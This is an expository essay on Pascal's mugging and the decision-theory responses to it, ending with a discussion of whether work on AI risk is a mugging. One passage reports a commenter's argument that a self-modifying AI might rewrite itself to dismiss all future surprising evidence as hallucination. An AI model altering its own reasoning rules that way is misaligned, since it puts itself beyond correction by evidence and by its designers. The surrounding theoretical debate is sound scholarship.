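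This is a more serious problem than the one in the alley, because the complexity penalty should favour short equations that fit all the data. One commenter protested that physicists do not judge theories by how many people they might affect, and that the same reasoning would have ruled out Archimedes' law of buoyancy, which affected billions of lives by making ocean travel and naval warfare possible. Someone pointed out in reply that a factor of 10^10 is trivial next to the evidence of watching something float in a bath. The penalty would have made no practical difference to Archimedes. It becomes insurmountable only when the numbers are far larger than the evidence can match.

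As with the doomsday argument, the agent could instead accept the vast future and doubt that it is one of the few who control that future. It might be hallucinating, or living in a simulation of the past. But then the telescope data could also be part of the illusion, and the agent would lose its reason for accepting the equations.

### The evidence that you are an early human

The penalty is much less severe for numbers based on the visible universe. Yudkowsky assumes that the reachable galaxies contain about 10^80 atoms and, very roughly, equates this with 10^80 centuries of future life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, each for about a century at most. If they decide what happens to the 10^80 centuries, they are in an extremely unusual position. The derivation of the penalty allowed for up to 10 occasions that could settle anyone's fate, so the prior probability of being in this position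 is about 10 × 10^11 / 10^80, or 10^-68.

Overcoming this penalty takes only 226 bits of evidence, which means the agent needs experiences that are 10^68 times more probable for an early human than for anyone else. Yudkowsky thinks looking around the room provides enough evidence, because if we take things at face value, only about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies. A leverage penalty therefore doesn't require anyone to deny that humanity's choices matter on this scale, which is important for arguments about AI risk.

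If there are 10^20 simulations of early human life for every real one, you can't tell by looking around the room whether yours is real, and your probable influence shrinks accordingly. But Yudkowsky points out that the leverage penalty gives no reason to believe in the simulations when the stakes are only 10^80.

You need experiences at least as rare as your leverage is large to justify believing you have it. No human experience could be rare enough for leverage over 3↑↑↑3 people. In a universe that size, Yudkowsky expects that almost everyone who seems to have such leverage is hallucinating. Some would be Boltzmann brains, minds formed by a chance arrangement of matter, complete with false memories. He considers this a reasonable conclusion about 3↑↑↑3 people, which leaves the question of what an agent should do when it still sees the sky open.

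### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky noticed only shortly before writing the essay that ordinary updating might partly solve the problem. In a second version of the dialogue, the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, and the agent gives this a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3. Then the sky opens. That morning, the agent would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing such a thing, so it treats the sight as evidence favouring the mugger by at least a billion to one. This raises the probability to 10^9/3↑↑↑3. The agent still insists that the chance of the mugger's honesty is so small "that God couldn't find it with an electron microscope", but multiplying it by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so the agent hands over the five dollars.

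The number of lives cancels out, as it did before the sky opened. An offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives with equally strong evidence would be worth the same billion, so the mugger has to provide better evidence, rather than name a larger number, to make his offer more valuable.

This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty, which makes a large difference if the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to specify:

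| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Expected lives saved, leverage penalty only | Expected lives saved, both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 1 | about 10^-301 |
| 10^9 | 10^9 | about 10^-292 |
| 10^301 | 10^301 | about 1 |

With both penalties, a billion-to-one surprise is not nearly enough to justify paying. But the agent now needs only about 1,000 bits of evidence before the offer is worth one life, and a mugger who can move planets could plausibly supply that. The combined prior therefore still lets an agent respond to evidence strong enough to make up for the complexity of the story.

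Yudkowsky found the reasoning "a bit suspicious" and possibly too clever. He preferred it to the original Muggle's response because the agent at least acts on what it sees, but he was still nervous about an agent that pays for something it is almost certain won't happen. The agent acts differently even though its beliefs have hardly changed, and beliefs matter for more than choosing between payoffs. A physicist who has ruled out the dark-energy equations also needs to predict the next telescope reading, and enormous stakes can't make up for a tiny probability when making that prediction.

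Our intuitions about the scene may also be misleading. One commenter noted that the most likely explanations for a hole in the sky give other reasons to pay. If the scene is a dream, paying five dollars costs nothing, and if the man really is a lord of the Matrix, it seems wise to do what he wants whether or not he keeps his promise. Most people would probably pay, but this doesn't show that they accept the calculation about a billion lives.

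### Questioning the prior

Yudkowsky would react differently. Before the sky opens, he would refuse to pay and accept that this commits him to a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 for the mugger's story. If the mugger asked whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and expect to be wrong only once, he would admit that he could not, but deny that this makes the story more probable. Raising the probability of every arbitrary claim on these grounds would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.

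When the sky opens, Yudkowsky makes a private joke, "You turned into a cat." He hands over the five dollars, asks if he can pay another twenty for other requests, and is ready to hear why his prior was wrong.

He defends this with a smaller example. Suppose you give a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then see evidence that favours it by 10^10 to one. A plain Bayesian update would raise the probability to 10^-90 and leave you as sceptical as before. Yudkowsky thinks you should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether you were right to choose 10^-100. If the claim is false, evidence this misleading should turn up by chance at most about once in 10^10 tries. At one try a day, a person with well-calibrated priors would wait ten billion days, or about 27 million years, to see it, so a mistake in the prior is a much better explanation.

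The rule applies only to claims distinctive enough for someone to have written them down in advance. Yudkowsky clarified this after a commenter mentioned the dice rolls in a game of Risk. The exact sequence of rolls is extremely improbable, but the players have every reason to believe it happened. Nobody picks out that sequence before the game, so its improbability is no reason to suspect a mistake.

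If an agent tried to do all this within ordinary probability theory, by including in its prior some chance that its own reasoning is wrong, the mugging would come back. Suppose the agent allows a one-in-a-million chance that the leverage penalty is a mistake, and without the penalty would give the mugger's story one chance in a billion. The story then has a probability of at least 10^-15 before the agent sees any evidence, and a googolplex multiplied by 10^-15 is still practically a googolplex. One commenter made a related objection to the penalty itself, arguing that our understanding of how people affect one another rests on a lifetime of limited evidence, so it can't justify near-infinite confidence that nobody will ever have such leverage.

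### Why imagined evidence does not count

The mugger exploits the same weakness in the last part of the dialogue, after the display in the sky turns out to have been imaginary. He points out that Yudkowsky would have taken him seriously if it had been real. No evidence that a human can receive is stronger than 10^(10^26) to one, so a coherent agent that would believe him after seeing the display must already give his story a probability of roughly 10^(-10^26) or more. Even at that probability, the chance to save 3↑↑↑3 lives is easily worth five dollars.

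Yudkowsky accepts that he is being incoherent and still refuses. His excuse is that his computing power is limited, so he can't see everything his beliefs imply. He compares this to a mathematician who accepts some axioms but doesn't know whether they imply a theorem X, and so gives X a probability of 50%. Someone then shows the mathematician a lemma Y, which looks likely to follow from the axioms and clearly implies X. The mathematician now gives "X and Y" a probability of 90%, although two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. Asked again about X, the mathematician raises its probability to 91%. The axioms haven't changed, but the mathematician has a better idea of what follows from them.

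On this view, seeing a real hole in the sky would show Yudkowsky that he had misjudged what his beliefs implied about the mugger. Imagining the hole doesn't show him this, just as imagining that someone has a brilliant lemma doesn't prove the theorem. The comparison explains why an agent with limited computing power can change its mind in this way without having been careless beforehand. It doesn't explain how large the change should be or which shocks should cause it. Yudkowsky called the idea "a tad underspecified" in the essay, and when a reader asked whether he had worked out the details, he replied that it was very underspecified, like almost everything about reasoning under these limits. He wasn't sure that an AI needed it.

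An AI that could modify itself might not keep such a rule. One commenter argued that before the AI sees anything shocking, it gives an infinitesimal probability to a real miracle and a meaningful probability to faulty or hacked sensors. It would therefore have reason to modify itself to treat all future miracles as hallucinations, since by its own calculations at that point, this would protect it from serious mistakes. Another commenter noted that a person who dismisses the hole in the sky as a hallucination will do much better if someone has put LSD in their drink, particularly if the voice from the sky asks them to kill someone instead of paying five dollars.

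### Evidence without limit

The argument that no evidence could be enough works only if each observation carries a limited amount of evidence. A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that probability theory sets no such limit, and that one bit of sensory data can carry far more than one bit of evidence. If an agent is certain enough that the next bit will be a one, a single zero could overcome a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3. Likewise, an agent could assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to ever seeing a hole in the sky, and believe the mugger if one appeared.

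Others answered that nobody could reasonably be so certain about what they will see. People hallucinate, and light and sound could in principle resemble a lord of the Matrix by chance. One reply argued that even a vast run of ones would not justify a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 for a zero. This seems right for an agent that learns from experience how reliable its senses are. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for a zero after n ones, so a century of ones at a megabit a second would lower the probability only to about one in 3 × 10^15.

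A harder case doesn't require unusual confidence in the senses. A commenter described a world in which people can build hypercomputers, machines more powerful than any ordinary computer. They use them to simulate arbitrarily many happy lives, and everyone in the simulations sees a floating sign saying they are simulated. If you trust this description and see no sign, you can be sure that you are not one of the simulated people, however many there are. Your ordinary experience is then enough evidence to cancel the leverage penalty completely.

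Yudkowsky at first defended this enormous update as no more than the evidence required. The commenter replied that such a world must have some modest prior probability, since a short description specifies it. Almost any action could then have astronomical expected value, because it might affect whether someone builds the hypercomputers. Yudkowsky answered, "That does sound like a problem." He had not considered that a finite set of assumptions could produce unlimited likelihood ratios about a person's exact situation. The penalty therefore fails both where illusions are possible, because the agent can never see enough evidence of its leverage, and where a sign rules them out, because the agent then has too much evidence.

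The same commenter suggested that a bounded utility function would produce the behaviour Yudkowsky wanted without changing the prior. Such a function caps the value of the mugger's promise, so the offer is not worth paying for while the probability that it is true is tiny. It could become worth paying for if strong evidence raised that probability to an ordinary level.

### A patch and a reply

The reader who called the combined penalties a patch also argued that a programmer can reasonably patch the known bugs in a website, but the stakes are too high to do this with the foundations of a powerful AI. Since the standard theories of belief and decision together give absurd results, the reader wanted Yudkowsky to find out which was wrong and replace it. *Pascal's Mugging*, his 2007 post, had offered no satisfactory resolution. Six years later he had a candidate, but a commenter persuaded him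 to call the problem "wide-open" by pointing out that even a correct proposal would need arguments strong enough to justify building it into an AI.

In *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed changing how the agent decides instead. He too would refuse in the alley and pay once the sky opened, but his concern was fraud. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money to someone with a gun. Similarly, if Mowshowitz paid anyone who named a huge number, he would give people a reason to name huge numbers. A man who can tear open the sky has no need to lie for five dollars, so paying him wouldn't encourage others to lie. Mowshowitz would pay even though he would still think it more likely that he was dreaming or had lost his mind.

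A reply under the post objected that these considerations all concern the real world, and that without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest would outweigh any harm from encouraging fraudsters. Mowshowitz answered that other agents who reason as he does, including those on other worlds, would make the same choice, so his policy could have vast effects too. He also said that before he meets a mugger, he gives such offers a probability low enough to ignore. Hearing the claim raises that probability sharply, which he accepts is inconsistent, but he keeps to the decision rule he chose beforehand. His answer therefore still depends on a tiny prior and on an update that Bayes' theorem does not allow.

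Mowshowitz would give more weight to a large number if it came from mathematics he could check. An agent following this rule could discount a googolplex that a stranger made up, but it would have to count the physicist's googolplex in full, because that number follows from equations that fit the telescope data.

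## Expected value in AI agents and in arguments about AI risk

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky worried that an AI, unlike a person, could not refuse to pay the mugger before resolving the theoretical problem. People who reach an absurd conclusion usually sense that something has gone wrong and drop the argument, but a program has no common sense outside its own code to check the result. A designer therefore has to work out what makes people refuse and build that into the program.

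Some critics of work on AI risk suspect that the people who do this work have themselves fallen for a Pascal's mugging. That dispute involves much smaller numbers, and it doesn't depend on how anyone designs an AI.

### Ideal agents and trained models

The agent Yudkowsky had in mind resembles AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI weights each possible environment by 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the standard version, each reward is bounded and later rewards count for less, so the total is also bounded and its expectation always converges.

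Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward with a utility function that the designer can choose. They find that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous, which means events far enough in the future can change utility only slightly. Such a function must also be bounded, since the agent has only finitely many actions and observations at each step. The result therefore doesn't apply to an agent that values every additional life equally without limit.

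Developers train today's language models mainly to predict the next piece of text, as Wyeth and Hutter note, and also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour. These models are neural networks and do not explicitly compute expected utility over all hypotheses, so de Blanc's theorem doesn't predict how one would answer a mugger, which depends on its training. The design problem arises for a system that chooses by explicitly calculating expected utility, whether a programmer wrote the calculation or a trained model learned to reason that way.

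### A ceiling on utility

A bounded utility function would stop the mugging. Suppose an agent's utility for n good lives is n/(n + 10^10). The first life adds about 10^-10, ten billion lives bring utility to one half, and it never reaches 1. If the agent gives the mugger's story a probability of 10^-15, the offer adds at most 10^-15 to expected utility, about as much as a hundred-thousandth of a life. If a hole in the sky raised the probability to one in 1,000, the offer would be worth about as much as saving ten million people for certain.

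Alex Mennen argued in 2017 that people who would refuse the mugger at any stakes already have bounded utility. If utility is unbounded, a gamble with any probability above zero is worth taking for a large enough prize. Mennen also imagined a choice between a civilization of 10^100 long, happy lives and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such lives and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but he thought almost everyone would choose the certainty. A penalty on improbable stories can't explain that choice, because neither probability is tiny. Mennen continued the discussion in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*.

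Mennen also doubted that anyone really believes what the leverage penalty implies. Suppose that after the sky opens, the mugger adds that some unlikely claim X is also true if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives. Most people would then consider betting on X at good enough odds, but an agent that still gave the mugger's story a probability near 1/3↑↑↑3 would have no reason to do so.

Another of Mennen's cases avoids the penalty. There are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, and a lord of the Matrix will approach exactly one of them, then kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. If you choose a single policy for all the copies in advance, it will apply to whichever copy he approaches, so it doesn't matter which one you are. The hypothesis is extremely unlikely, but there is no reason to lower its probability to 1/3↑↑↑3. An agent with unbounded utility reasoning this way should therefore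 adopt a policy of paying.

The philosopher Vann McGee (1999), in *An airtight Dutch book*, gave a different argument for a ceiling. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In McGee's case, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers you an endless series of bets on when that will happen. Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, sets out the bets in units of utility:

| Bet | You lose | You win | Expected gain |
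|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 10 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 22 if the first tails is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | 0.03125 |

Every bet is favourable, but anyone who takes them all loses 1 unit no matter which toss is the first to land tails. If it is toss 3, for example, they win 9 on the second bet and lose 10 on the third. The stakes grow without limit, so nobody could offer the whole series to an agent with bounded utility. McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded.

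Yudkowsky replied that an agent could take the first 3↑↑↑3 bets and then stop. There is no best place to stop, just as there is no largest whole number, so an agent that fails to find one is not irrational. He also argued that a ceiling on utility would not prevent a similar problem. An agent whose utility can't exceed 1 might be offered 0.5 today, then the chance to exchange it for 0.75 tomorrow, 0.875 the day after, and so on. If it always accepts the exchange, it never collects anything. Wyeth and Hutter describe nearly the same case, in which waiting one more step always increases the reward. A ceiling alone doesn't exclude this case, but their requirement of continuity does.

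The reply to McGee works for a series of bets because the agent can accept some and turn down the rest. It is less useful against the mugger, because there the endless series is made up of hypotheses about a single act. An agent adding up the act's expected value over these hypotheses can't stop partway without ignoring some of them.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that an artificial bound gives an agent "the wrong morality". At some point, the agent will prefer a 50% chance of a decillion (10^33) units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3↑↑↑3 units, which seemed stupid to him. The example curve above produces this preference because both prizes are so close to the ceiling that only the probabilities matter.

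A ceiling on utility can also make the value of helping people here depend on what happens in places we can't affect. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that it would be implausible to say that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people is trivial because things went well in remote galaxies long ago. On the example curve, if 10^20 good lives already exist elsewhere, one more adds only about 10^-30. The mugging then returns, because utility is still about 10^-10 short of the ceiling. A 10^-15 chance of closing that gap is worth about 10^-25, the same as adding 100,000 good lives.

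An upper bound on utility stops promises but not threats, so utility needs a lower bound too. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound especially hard to accept, since additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another option is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a LessWrong post, tries to give a principled reason for this. It argues that expected value is a sensible guide to single bets because the average result over a lifetime of similar bets approaches the expected one, but that a lifetime is too short for this to happen with extremely improbable prizes. If you accepted one deal every second for 60 years, each with a 10^-21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives, you would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none of them paid off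 would be 0.999999999998.

The post therefore suggests ignoring a probability if you would expect the outcome to happen less than once in all the deals of that kind you could make in your life. It concedes that a threshold of one is probably too high, since it would imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts. A lower threshold would avoid this, but a reader objected that choosing it just means declaring the level at which you stop worrying.

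The same reader pointed out that the results depend on how you divide up the risks. Suppose an unhealthy diet gives you a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. If you consider each disease separately, you can ignore them all. But if the risks are independent, you have about a 63% chance of getting at least one. The reader thought this would be much more dangerous in an AI. A program would need some rule for deciding which outcomes to count as one.

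A sharp threshold also makes behaviour change abruptly. If you expect to live 80 years, you would ignore a near-infinite harm that strikes every 80.01 years but devote your life to preventing one that strikes every 79.99 years. Another reader considered phasing the threshold in gradually, but saw that a harm so much worse than everything else would still dominate decisions, just at a lower frequency, and concluded that only something like bounded utility would solve the problem.

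Beckstead and Thomas add that every exact outcome may fall below the threshold. For example, a one-half probability of ten more years of happy life is spread over countless slightly different ways those years could go, each extremely improbable. Their improved version applies to the whole range of outcomes and ignores the extreme ends except to break ties. This avoids the problem of dividing outcomes too finely, though they think it still leads to an especially implausible kind of caution.

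### Why every theory has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an unwelcome feature. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them your ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of giving you 10^50,000 years.

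A theory can respond in three ways:

- A *reckless* theory will give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A *timid* theory will sometimes refuse to accept a slightly lower probability, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- A *non-transitive* theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's trades. If a theory is not timid, some larger prize will always make up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops can bring the probability from 1 down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect in the chain must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit, and timid otherwise.

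Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity leads to stranger refusals than turning down one of the trades, which may seem sensible. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A second plan has the same 10% chance of success, but success saves 10,000 people in 99% of cases and 999 in the remaining 1%. The second plan seems clearly better. The same change can be repeated, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes in total, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, this final plan must be better than the original, but a timid theory may still prefer the original.

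Recklessness has its own problems, since a reckless agent that allows for infinite payoffs will prefer even the slightest chance of one to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent will also become reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory and handles its uncertainty about which theory is right by maximising expected utility. A reader of *Trust in Bayes* had raised much the same issue, asking whether someone unsure if their utility was bounded should assume it wasn't, since more would then be at stake. A designer who bounds an agent's utility would therefore also have to stop the agent from treating the bound as one hypothesis among others.

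The leverage penalty does not escape the dilemma. An agent with the penalty and unbounded utility is still reckless, since it would accept the devil's last ticket if it believed the stated odds. The penalty leaves the agent's values unchanged and only makes it doubt that anyone is offering such odds, so its behaviour depends entirely on a prior that nobody has fully justified.

### Are people who work on AI risk being mugged?

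Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and he denies that this argument is a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he regrets inventing the term, because people had begun using it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever its probability. High stakes do not imply a low probability. He also thinks a future of 10^80 centuries of life is far too small to cause the problem he had described, since ordinary experience can overcome the corresponding leverage penalty.

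He argues that it makes little difference if you are unusual even among people alive today. Suppose 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the future. They are one in ten million of the 10^11 humans who have lived. Being an early human at all was already improbable by a factor of about 10^68, so someone who accepts that shouldn't find the additional factor of 10^7 incredible.

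This answers the technical problem, but many people use the term "Pascal's mugging" more loosely. A 10^-20 chance of saving 10^40 lives doesn't make any sum diverge, but they would still think it foolish to choose that chance over saving thousands of people for certain. Yudkowsky does not defend such bets. He has said that people who work on existential risks (threats of human extinction or permanent ruin) should not argue from tiny probabilities, because projects with a moderate chance of success would be a better use of the money. He also thinks that an argument that works for any probability, however small, makes people insensitive to evidence.

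### The chance of making a difference

Some people who worry about AI put the risk far above Pascalian levels. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Sceptics sometimes say that they put the risk at only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, so they would be falling for Pascal's Wager if they worked on it.

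Neither estimate is enough, because a donor or researcher needs to know the chance that their own contribution will avert a catastrophe. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrated this with a story in which God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. He argues that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that handing over your wallet will change the outcome is still tiny.

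The two probabilities can be far apart. Suppose that 10,000 people together reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one percentage point. Each person's average share of that reduction is one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to 8,000 lives per person, not counting future generations. If the group reduced the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, each person's share would be one in a billion, or 8 lives.

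The next person to join may add much less than this average, and their effect could even be negative. A commenter noted that many people in AI safety believe some respected projects in the field increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. A calculation that includes only the chance of helping leaves out the chance of making things worse.

The coin story's writer thought that an individual's chance was still high enough, partly because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a head of government or the head of an AI company. Another forum writer defended acting on one-in-a-million chances by pointing out that people already do so. Pilots practise for engine failures, although fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by one. The chance of casting the decisive vote in an election with more than ten million voters can also be less than one in a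 million, yet few people would say that voters are being mugged. Asteroid defence addresses a risk of roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century.

These comparisons show that a small individual contribution is no reason to reject an otherwise sound collective project, but they don't show that the figure for AI is right. Airlines have records of engine failures and astronomers have counts of asteroids, while the one percentage point in the example is an assumption. A commenter suggested that whether a probability is based on data matters more than how small it is. On this view, even a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth acting on if good statistics support it, and a probability is Pascalian if it is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

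### Discounting weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, similarly thinks people should discount an estimate of enormous value when the support for it is weak. For example, suppose the value of most charitable projects follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a particular project is worth 1,000. If the estimate has a standard error of 1, Bayes' theorem gives an adjusted value of 500. If the error is as large as the estimate itself, the adjusted value is about 0.001. Exaggerating doesn't help if the error grows in proportion, since a claim of 1,000,000 with an error of 1,000,000 would be worth even less.

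Critics objected that priors like this imply absurdly low probabilities. On the bell curve above, the prior probability of a project worth 1,000 is less than one in 10^200,000, a level of confidence similar to that of Pascal's Muggle. Karnofsky replied that his prior was about how good an action is compared with the alternatives, not about how many lives it might save. Someone who compares a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^30 lives with a 50% chance of saving one might have overestimated the first or left out most of the good the second would do. The one person saved may help others, with some small chance of an enormous effect.

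He also denied that a low prior makes people immune to evidence. If someone promises to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, you give each number a tiny probability, but you will readily believe the one they announce. Karnofsky did not reject all work on existential risk, but he thought a charity in this field needed a strong case that it could make a difference, however large the stakes.

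*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) shows what can happen to someone who doesn't ask for such a case. The mugger relies on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magical powers. He appeals to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect the whole future. If the future could contain 10^50 lives, a 10^-30 chance that handing over a wallet will save it is worth 10^20 lives in expectation. Balfour considers this more insidious than Bostrom's version because the premises are much harder to dismiss.

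One reply is to apply the same reasoning to the alternatives. If giving away a wallet has a tiny chance of changing humanity's future, so does keeping it or spending the money on malaria nets. A child who survives malaria might later help to prevent a catastrophe or cause one. The huge number then appears in the expected value of every option, and the mugger needs evidence that his use of the money is better than the others. A charity that works on AI risk needs the same kind of evidence, but it can at least try to provide it by showing what its researchers have done and why this should make a catastrophe less likely.
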